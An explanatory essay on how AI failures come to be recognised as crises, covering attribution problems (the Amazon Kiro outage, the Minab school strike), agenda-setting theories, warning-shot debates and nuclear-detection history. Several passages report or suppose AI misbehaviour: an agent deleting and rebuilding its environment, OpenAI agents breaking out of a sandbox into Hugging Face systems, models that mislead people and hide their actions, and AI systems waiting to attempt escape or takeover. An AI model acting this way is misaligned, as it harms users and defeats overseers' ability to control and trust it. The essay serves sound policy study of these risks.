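# Recognizing AI failures as crises: attribution, legibility, incident reporting and forensics

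## How an AI failure becomes a recognized crisis

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer health questions and help armed forces sort through possible targets, and some of their failures do serious harm. Governments respond to only some of those failures. Which ones they respond to depends partly on the scale of the harm and partly on legibility, meaning how easily people outside a system can see that a failure happened, what caused it and why it matters.

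An AI failure can be diffuse, delayed or misattributed, which can make it harder to recognize as a crisis than a nuclear detonation. A detonation is instantaneous and unmistakable, and there are few suspects because few states hold nuclear weapons.

Diffuse harm is spread over so many people that no single case looks unusual. Suppose a chatbot with a hundred million users gives slightly wrong advice about drug doses, and one user in a hundred thousand falls ill as a result. Each of these thousand patients sees a different doctor, who has seen the same complaint many times before.

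The harm from an AI failure can come late, or people can learn its cause late. In mid-December 2025 a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. The public heard of a possible link to AI only in February 2026, when the Financial Times, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to the system. Amazon denies that the tool was at fault. The attribution lag is the time from an event until someone able to act on it identifies its cause. If the Financial Times is right, the lag was about two months for outsiders, though people inside Amazon may well have known much sooner.

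Misattribution means blaming a harm on the wrong cause. On February 28, 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics soon blamed AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who blamed human analysts instead. In September, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times) relayed a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had faulted both AI and the analysts.

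### Five steps from failure to response

Between a failure and a government response lie at least five steps:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to an AI system.
3. Someone traces it to an answerable party, such as the developer, the organization using the system, or an attacker.
4. People with influence read it as a sign of wider danger.
5. Governments act.

Attribution means tracing a harm to its cause. The list splits it into two parts because either can fail without the other. For example, an investigator may know that an AI system did the damage but not whose system it was.

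Specialists disagree about which events should enter this chain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Some public collections of incident reports also include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. There is also no agreed rule for whether a model that slightly harms many people has caused one incident or thousands.

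A warning shot is a limited failure that people take as evidence that a much worse one is possible. Whether an event counts as a warning shot depends on how people interpret it, so one minister can see a near miss as a warning while another sees it as a curiosity.

### Where the chain breaks

A company that monitors its own systems will miss some of what goes wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues on generative AI cloud services, where people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Engineers build monitors to catch service faults like these, so monitors probably miss a larger share of the harm that is spread thinly across users. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some diffuse harm may be undetectable for the companies that build or run a system, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. The patients in the invented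 example could report the harm only if they first suspected the chatbot.

A failing system can also behave well most of the time. An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* describes a model that withholds information, then misleads people, and then acts against their intentions, while looking normal for most of that period.

Even when people notice a harm, the organization that holds the evidence of AI's role often has reasons to keep quiet. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) points out that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools in its 13-hour outage a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Fortune (2026) reported in March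 that internal Amazon documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. The deletion may have corrected an error in the draft, but nobody outside the company can check. Governments also hold back information. When reporters asked whether AI had a role in the Minab strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment, citing the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

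AI agents make it harder to trace a failure to its cause. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes AI tools "empowered to take action on their own". Kiro is one such tool, and according to the Financial Times' sources, it responded to the engineers' task by deleting and rebuilding the environment it was working in. Because people gave the permission and the agent chose the step, "user error" and "AI failure" can both describe the same event.

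Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems so that the agents' mistakes stay harmless. This isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

After a failure, the main evidence is the transcript, which records what the agent did and, if the developer kept it, the reasoning the agent wrote out as it worked (its chain of thought). Investigators can use the transcript to tell whether the agent made a mistake on its own or followed a person's instruction. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems now built for agents may not keep enough information for investigators, and that logging users' data raises privacy problems.

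*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that RAND, an American policy institute, ran in 2025, in which the players' response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Fifty players, 17 of them current or former US government principals or staff, took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody told the players who was behind it. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war that required moves to forestall China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The players judged these responses mutually exclusive,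 but they found some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

Two-hour role-plays are weak evidence of what a real government would do, and RAND wrote this scenario to highlight the loss of control over AI. The dilemma is still plausible. A government that cannot identify the culprit must either act on a guess or limit itself to defensive measures while it waits.

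People may treat a harm as a one-off even when they know what caused it and who was responsible. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that framing determines whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that needs an exceptional response. More facts may not settle the matter, because people interpret the evidence for AI risks differently, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes. The paper leaves open which warning shots would matter to which decision makers. Political scientists use a related term, "focusing event", for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes an issue up the political agenda.

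A warning then has to reach someone with the power to act. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could stop it. They argue that disagreement over where a threshold for action lies, or whether anything has crossed it, can block coordinated action. Official planning may also overlook the danger. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those assessed as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues also rated capabilities a government could use in a range of AI crises, and judged that most of those they rated could not be used in time without advance preparation. This result is tentative because they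 covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating themselves.

A failure of attribution can also recur at this last stage. Wilkinson and colleagues cite COVID-19 as a warning. Its origins were disputed, and governments could blame particular actors instead of admitting a shared weakness, so an enormous crisis produced few lasting international mechanisms.

### An illustrative sum

The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds 70% of the time, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

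0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17% of the time. Now suppose that a reform, say much better forensic work, lifts a single step to 95%. The result is 0.95 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.23, about 23%. Making that step perfect would add only one more percentage point. To bring the whole chain to even odds by improving every step equally, each would have to succeed about 87% of the time.

If the steps are unequal, the effect of an improvement depends on which step improves. With one step at 30% and the other four at 70%, the chain succeeds about 7% of the time. Adding 25 percentage points to the weak step raises that to about 13%, while adding them to one of the stronger steps raises it to about 10%.

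All these numbers are invented and are not real-world estimates. Multiplying them is valid as long as each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. It is doubtful, though, that a reform could change one figure without changing the others. For example, fuller transcripts would help investigators tell that an AI system was involved and whose it was, and firm answers to both questions would probably make it easier to argue that there is a wider danger.

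Political attention can also come before attribution and help produce the investigation that attribution needs. Albergotti reports that in March 2026, while the Minab investigation was still pending, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the US defense secretary to question how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes.

### Blaming AI by mistake

The sum includes only real AI failures that go unrecognized. The opposite error is false attribution, which means blaming an AI system for what people or ordinary software did. A government that acts on a false attribution will fix the wrong thing, and each mistake that comes to light makes the next accurate accusation easier to dismiss.

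For some months the Minab strike looked like a clear case of human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. But meanwhile *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, had stated that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude" (a model made by Anthropic), "caused a fatal targeting error". The page has a notice that the entry should not be taken as an official OECD view. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also has an entry on the strike, which includes an article with a headline saying that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is "far more worrying".

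The September reports fit neither version. According to Hindustan Times, Pentagon investigators found that faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI all contributed, and officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had cut the time for checking targets. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but the observations went into a system not connected to the main targeting database. The same article stresses that the available reporting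 does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

If this account is right, the software did not originate the mistake, but people's trust in it may have removed a check that would have caught the mistake. Neither "AI did it" nor "people did it" describes such a failure well. A looser standard for naming AI as a cause would include more of these mixed cases, but also more cases in which AI played no part. Better evidence could reduce both missed cases and false attributions, but the Pentagon has not published its full investigation.

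## Theories of which events move governments

Even if the Pentagon published everything it knows about the Minab strike, no government would have to act on it. Political scientists have studied for four decades why officials take up some problems and ignore others that are just as serious. They use "agenda" to mean the set of issues that officials are actively considering. A place on the agenda does not guarantee a new policy. Officials must still choose one idea over its competitors and formally make it policy, a step that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls adoption.

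An invented case helps compare the main theories. Suppose hundreds of lenders use the same AI model to score loan applications, and it undercounts the income of people who work for several employers at once. The lenders receive a million applications a year from such people, and the model wrongly rejects 3% of them, or 30,000. Each rejection letter gives low income as the reason, as many correct letters do. After two years and 60,000 wrong rejections, a university researcher comparing records from several lenders finds the pattern and publishes it.

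### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on US health care and transport policy for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently:

- The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention.
- The policy stream holds the solutions that people have put forward.
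- The politics stream covers who holds power, what interest groups want and the national mood, meaning politicians' sense of what the public wants.

The streams can join during a window of opportunity, when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and the chance to choose it. Policy entrepreneurs, people working to get a particular proposal adopted, try to use the window before it closes, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close unused. Attention tends to shift suddenly to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand.

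*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that problems get noticed through indicators, feedback and focusing events. Indicators are statistics that show a problem changing, and feedback is what officials learn from running existing programs. Kingdon thought that these often needed "a little push" from a focusing event. He used that term broadly, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. One of his symbols was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine because people already vaguely sensed that costs were climbing.

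For two years, the faulty loan model would add almost nothing to Kingdon's problem stream. Thirty thousand extra rejections would barely change national lending statistics, and complaints would reach lenders one at a time. Kingdon's account therefore implies that government would neglect the problem, with two exceptions. The model might reject a senator's daughter, which would count as personal experience. The researcher's finding might have no effect on its own, but if it was published while the legislature was already debating a consumer credit bill, a sponsor could quickly add a rule requiring lenders to audit their scoring models.

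### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, found Kingdon's idea of a focusing event too loose to measure. His working paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) proposes dropping symbols and personal experiences from the definition, since neither happens at a definite time and place. That leaves events that force an issue onto the agenda, often against the wishes of people who would rather keep it quiet.

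His own definition dates from 1997. The loan model meets some of its criteria and fails others:

- The event is sudden. The model's errors build up over two years, so they fail this test, although the researcher's publication is sudden.
- It is relatively rare. A fault of this kind may be rare, but its visible sign, a rejected application, is very common.
- People can reasonably call it harmful, or it reveals the possibility of future harm. The errors pass once someone has shown the pattern.
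- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable area or community of interest. People with several employers have an interest in common, but they live all over the country and few know that they belong to a group.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. This depends on who finds the fault. If the company that built the model finds it first, the company can prepare its defense before anyone else knows.

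Birkland's definition therefore implies neglect during the two years and only modest attention afterwards. He calls an event that meets all the criteria a "potential" focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will attract.

COVID-19 is a hard case for the definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one spread over months and across the world. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases from 1995 into 2020 in the New York Times and in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say on the floor of the US Congress. They concluded that COVID-19 did not fit the classic definition but still had a profound effect on both agendas. Evidently, an enormous harm can draw attention without being sudden. They also argue that indicators and focusing events can't be sharply separated, because indicators that accumulate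 fast enough can shock officials much as a disaster does. The disclosure of 60,000 wrong rejections in a single morning might have a little of that effect.

### Stone's causal stories

Officials who notice a harm still have to decide what kind of harm it is. Deborah Stone, another political scientist, examined how they do so in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022). A causal story is an account of how a harm came about and who, if anyone, is to blame. Stone sorted these stories by whether someone acted on purpose and whether they intended the consequences. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives floods and hurricanes as examples of accidental causes, and companies that put profit ahead of pollution control as an intentional one.

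All four of Stone's stories could be told about the loan model:

| | Someone intended the consequences | Nobody intended the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone acted on purpose** | Intentional: managers knew that the model rejected these applicants and kept it because they were costly to serve. | Inadvertent: the developer chose its training data carelessly and never tested the model on people with several employers. |
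| **Nobody guided the action** | Mechanical: managers once set a rule to avoid these applicants, and the software has carried it out ever since without anyone deciding a case. | Accidental: a freak fault in the data, which no reasonable test would have caught, corrupted the income figures. |

Stone's central claim is that political outcomes depend on which story about a problem's cause people accept. Each side acts as if it were looking for the true cause while trying to make its own version the basis for policy. The developer of the loan model would call the fault an accident, because lawmakers don't legislate against bad luck. Consumer groups would blame carelessness, or intent if they found an email showing that managers knew. A strong story with a culprit would draw far more attention than one about a "computer glitch".

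Stone classed machines that run amok as accidents, along with the weather, so "the AI did it" can work as an excuse even though it sounds like an accusation. Drawing on Stone, DeLeo and colleagues argue that people who share responsibility for harm in a disaster can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, which moves the blame from human failings to chance.

Evidence still matters in Stone's account. An email can settle whether managers knew, but not whether the remedy should be a fine, an audit rule or a ban on automated lending. The fight over the story continues in the debate over the remedy.

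### Creeping crises

Researchers traditionally define a crisis as a widely recognized threat to shared values that calls for an urgent response under deep uncertainty. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes creeping crises, which do not fit this definition. A creeping crisis develops over a long time, with no clear beginning or end, and smaller events are early signs of it. Public attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities deal with it only in part. It may get worse after it seems to have peaked.

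A creeping crisis can go undetected, but it can also be widely called urgent and still not be fully addressed. The case studies in Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard's *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* include antimicrobial resistance, which doctors have warned about for decades. Because ignorance doesn't explain all the neglect, better detection would not prevent all of it.

If the loan model followed this pattern, newspapers would cover the researcher's findings for a week, the developer would correct the income calculation, and a regulator would promise to watch the industry more closely. Hundreds of lenders would still rely on one model, and the harm from its next fault, perhaps to people who have recently moved from abroad, would build up just as quietly. The harm from the first fault would have no clear end, since a family that missed out on a mortgage in the first year might still be renting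 ten years later.

The four accounts agree about the two years of silence but differ about what follows publication. Kingdon would look for a bill already under debate, Birkland for a sudden shock, and Stone for a culprit. Boin and colleagues would expect a burst of attention and a partial fix. If a legislature passed a broad law on automated lending within months, though nobody had drafted one beforehand and no culprit had emerged, none of the four accounts would easily explain it.

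### Explaining after the fact

Birkland calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events only after they have happened. He judged an event's importance by its effects, generally over the following two years. At first he assumed that an event with a definite time and place would reduce ambiguity about what had gone wrong. He came to doubt this because large events become symbols, which people arguing about policy interpret to suit their own positions.

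Birkland's earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), did find that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen the issue or to contain it. But events can draw attention without leading to a law, as American school shootings repeatedly have. Even when a law passes, it may not reflect any learning. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing institutions.

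Kingdon's framework has a similar limit. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a way to explain policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It identifies which streams to watch but does not give the odds that they will meet. Researchers in this field also choose their cases mostly from events that somebody noticed. A diffuse harm that never came to light would leave no record in newspapers or Congress, so their studies probably understate how often serious harms go unrecognized.

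The theories are more useful for ruling out events than for predicting which ones will move governments. The loan model is predictably a poor candidate for rapid government action. An AI agent that cut off a city's electricity on a winter evening would be a much stronger candidate, because the event would be sudden, harmful and known to everyone at once, but even that could lead only to a hearing and a report.

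### The hopeful case for warning shots

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a warning shot to move governments in a way that years of argument have not. Legislators find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that exists only in forecasts, but after a real failure, advocates can ask them to respond to something that has happened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

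The hope also rests on how companies now build AI. They replace their models often, and a model can be excellent at one task but poor at a closely related one. Such a model might attempt something harmful, misjudge its abilities and fail in public. Earlier writers tended to assume that a dangerous system would show no sign of trouble until it was too late to stop it.

An AI failure can move governments to prevent a larger danger only if it comes early enough for prevention to be possible and people see the two as the same kind of problem. A car maker that recalls a faulty self-driving system does not usually conclude that AI might escape human control. The hopeful view that failures will prompt action would be much less plausible if an AI system caused serious harm, nobody disputed the cause, and officials who had said they were waiting for evidence held the same positions a year later.

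### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, because one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug. He considers the usual definition circular, since it amounts to people promising to believe in a risk once an event has convinced them of it.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself when it threatened some users in 2023. It clearly could not carry out the threats, so people laughed, set its words to music and shared jokes about it. Gwern compares this with a small child who threatens to kill an adult. Adults find the child funny because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has the same assurance about AI systems.

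Several times during the Cold War, commanders almost ordered a nuclear attack. Some people take these near misses as proof of great danger, and others as proof that the safeguards held. Gwern thinks people usually settle on the second, more comfortable view because they have reasons to carry on as before. Accident investigators call this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a fault as normal because nothing terrible followed it.

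Gwern's argument works well against anyone who plans just to wait for a warning, but it depends on narrowly defining a warning shot as an event that does no harm at all. Many people also use the term for limited disasters, and a disaster with victims is harder to laugh off. People can also avoid the circularity by saying beforehand what would change their minds. In one online discussion, a participant defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant skeptics. This definition is demanding, but surveys before and after an incident could show whether the incident met it.

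Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology propose defining five severity levels for loss of control over AI in advance, so that policymakers know when to step in without having to understand the technical details. At level 3, people can still reverse what is happening. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, and the system may be hiding what it does. The levels leave less room for argument, but someone must still judge whether a situation is reversible, and the system's developer and a regulator may disagree.

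There is also evidence against the idea that repetition makes people complacent. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that policy windows tend to open as experience of similar events builds up, rather than after a single disaster. If so, the fifth AI incident of a certain kind should move officials more than the first did, whereas Gwern's argument implies that it should move them less. Comparing official reactions across a series of similar incidents would show which effect is stronger.

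### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for it. People who see a little smoke often stay seated because nobody else is moving. An alarm gets them up partly because everyone hears it at once, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent moment for AI, when everyone would know that everyone else knew it was time to act.

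He and Nate Soares develop the point in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that danger does not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Early attempts to deceive people or escape are easy to dismiss because they happen rarely and in artificial tests. By the time the attempts are more competent, people are used to hearing about them. Developers also have an incentive to play down worrying results, even to themselves, so experts may never agree on what any single observation means.

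Yudkowsky and Soares add that a disaster big enough to frighten people would probably come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligent one would not fail. People could then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they should hurry to build better defenses.

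They also doubt that AI companies could learn much from a failure. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers can retrain a misbehaving model, but they usually cannot explain what went wrong inside it.

Much of this depends on the claim that the range between systems too weak to alarm anyone and systems too capable to fail is narrow. A contributor to an earlier online debate disagreed and expected large failures that look like malice, such as AI assistants threatening their users or AI employees embezzling money. He thought there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that all AI systems would wait to misbehave until they tried to take over the world. But he also thought that companies might gradually eliminate the visible failures and be left only with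 systems that wait.

A serious, visible, but failed attempt by an AI system to escape human control would count against Yudkowsky's position. So would broad agreement, soon after such an attempt, about what it means. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is relevant to both.

### A list of conditions

Some supporters of a halt to frontier AI development have broken the question into eight conditions. Their list is useful because it exposes which part of the hope is weakest in any given scenario. An effective warning shot would have to:

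- be likely to happen at all;
- come early enough for prevention;
- have a visceral impact on people;
- be sudden, so that people do not adjust to it bit by bit;
- be unexpected enough to make people reexamine their beliefs;
- look to the public like something AI caused, whether or not it did;
- provoke a backlash against further AI development;
- find a legitimate, well-formed policy response already available, with advocates in a position to promote it.

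A pandemic that began with AI's help would certainly have a visceral impact, but investigators might be unable to trace it to AI. Scientists still cannot say where the 1918 influenza began, and an AI-designed virus might carry no trace of its design. The company whose model helped the culprit might have deleted the conversations, or the culprit might have split the work among several accounts. Even if investigators established AI's role, governments might want more AI to speed up vaccine research.

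A cyberattack on a power grid or water system would be easier to attribute to AI, because the speed of the attack can reveal that AI agents carried it out. The list still predicts a weak backlash, since the obvious defense against AI-assisted attackers is AI-assisted defenders. It concludes that there may well never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

This conclusion depends on what counts as adequate. Stopping AI development would require a backlash, but a government could require stronger sandboxes or faster incident reports while remaining enthusiastic about AI. If backlash is not required, both scenarios look more promising. The list also requires both surprise and a ready response, which are hard to combine, although specialists can prepare for an event that still surprises the public. If a government placed firm limits on AI development after a slow, widely predicted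 failure, that would suggest the list is too strict.

### Political will and ready-made policies

Other arguments put less weight on the event and more on the people ready to act on it. Cairney and Zahariadis argue that this preparation matters because attention usually moves on before anyone can design a policy. On this view, a muddled incident may lead to more government action when a senator already has a policy prepared than a clear incident would when no one does.

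Yudkowsky and Soares give the Iraq War as a disturbing example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to remove that government, and the attacks gave them an opening. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence research, if people inside governments were ready beforehand.

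The paper uses COVID-19 to show the reverse. Biosecurity experts had long worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic gave governments a strong reason to restrict that research whether or not a laboratory leak had caused it, because even the possibility was alarming. According to the paper, such work was still largely unrestricted around the world as of August 2025, and the issue had become more partisan. But two examples chosen to make a point are weak evidence, and many other things were happening in both cases.

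One campaigner for a pause in AI development wants to prepare the public too, by teaching people about the danger so that they recognize it when it appears. The campaigner imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and lets thousands of patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest.

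But the hospital story also shows that clarity matters. If investigators had identified the AI system within a day, the competing explanations would have had less time to spread. Clear evidence can also help create political will by giving legislators a culprit and making the old policy politically risky to defend. The Iraq example shows that political will without clarity can lead to a forceful response against the wrong target.

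Opponents of a new policy can prepare as well. Birkland describes how supporters of change try to attach their proposal to an event quickly, while opponents try to delay action until the alarm has faded and people have begun to consider the policy's drawbacks. An unclear cause helps the opponents, because they can reasonably ask to wait for the investigation.

Political will is easy to invoke after the fact because people can infer it from whether a law passed. A fair test would measure will before the incident, for example by counting draft bills, committed sponsors and agencies with legal power to act. The claim that will matters more than the clarity of the incident would be weaker if well-prepared bills kept failing because nobody could establish the incident's cause, or if clear incidents kept producing strong laws in countries where nobody had prepared any.

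## Historical cases of visible and hidden failures

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a danger that nobody can overlook, so their history is a good test of whether clear events produce strong rules. Governments took many years to act on the clearest nuclear event, and they noticed some of the others only with special equipment or luck. Several software and automation failures were even harder to recognize because the organizations responsible first blamed the users or denied that anything had gone wrong.

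### Hiroshima

On August 6, 1945, an American plane dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 70,000 to 140,000. Sixteen hours after the explosion, President Harry Truman identified the weapon and publicly attributed the attack to the United States. Only the effects of radiation remained in dispute. Some American officials dismissed reports of radiation sickness as propaganda, although people with no visible wounds were dying weeks later.

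International rules took much longer. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority to control atomic energy, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and the proposal failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968. By then, 23 years after Hiroshima, five countries had the bomb.

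Hiroshima was a deliberate attack, so it is an imperfect model for an accident. Still, the two governments agreed about what had happened but wanted incompatible remedies, so better evidence would not have resolved their disagreement.

### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. Burr (2009) uses declassified US documents to describe how the Americans found out. On September 3, filters on a weather plane making a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. This was the American detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. In a September 9 report later highlighted by Foreign Policy, the head of the CIA could tell Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific.

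Analysts therefore looked for independent confirmation. More planes, including British ones north of Scotland, collected air samples, and the US Navy tested rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C. The products of a nuclear explosion decay at different, known rates, so chemists could work out the age of the debris from its composition. They concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between August 27 and 30. Truman announced the test 25 days after it happened, on September 23.

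The system that detected the test was new. The US military received orders to build it in September 1947, and an interim version began operating routinely only in the spring of 1949. Without it, intelligence analysts would not have recognized that the Soviets had a bomb. Three days before Truman's announcement, a CIA office repeated its estimate that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

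According to Burr, the discovery helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 US government report that called for massive military spending rather than restraint.

### Fallout and the Lucky Dragon

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was about 80 miles away, outside the declared danger zone. White ash from the shattered coral fell on its 23 crew members, who soon developed burns and nausea. They reached their home port two weeks later, and a newspaper published the story on March 16.

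Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone and that chemicals in the coral had probably caused the skin injuries. But Japanese scientists found the products of a nuclear explosion in samples of the ash. The boat's radio operator died in September. By the following summer, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

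Fallout also spread thinly around the world, and this harm was much less obvious than burns on a boat's crew. Scientists traced the fallout through strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth as if it were calcium. Starting in 1958, researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth, eventually hundreds of thousands of them, and found that strontium-90 levels had risen with nuclear testing.

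In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Lucky Dragon had made testing a public issue nine years earlier, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also influenced the treaty because it had frightened both sides. The treaty left underground testing legal because the three governments could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell underground tests from earthquakes.

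### The Vela flash

At 00:53 UTC on September 22, 1979, an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as a shell of heated air hides its interior. As the shell cools, it becomes transparent again, and light from the interior escapes in a second pulse, which lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy.

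Most government scientists at first thought the flash was a nuclear test. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, wrote that he would bet two to one on it. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) published the findings of a CIA-sponsored panel, which judged in October 1979 that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. But nobody could find radioactive fallout, and the satellite was more than two years past its design lifetime.

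The White House appointed its own panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Garwin was a member and had changed his mind. The panel relied mainly on a mismatch between the satellite's two light sensors. When both receive light from the same distant source, their readings should rise and fall in a fixed relationship. During the second pulse that relationship drifted, as it might if the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel suggested sunlight reflecting off debris from a tiny meteoroid.

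Wright and De Geer challenged this reasoning in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017). They point out that the sensors also drifted apart during confirmed nuclear tests, though later in the pulse, and that the panel had cut off its comparison data before the drift began. They calculate that most debris from a meteoroid would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. They attribute the earlier drift in the 1979 signal to the satellite's age, an explanation that later equipment tests partly support. In a 2018 companion paper, also titled *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright argue that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep fits fallout from a small test. Together with underwater sound recordings from 1979, this makes a nuclear test the likelier explanation, but the US government has never officially settled the question.

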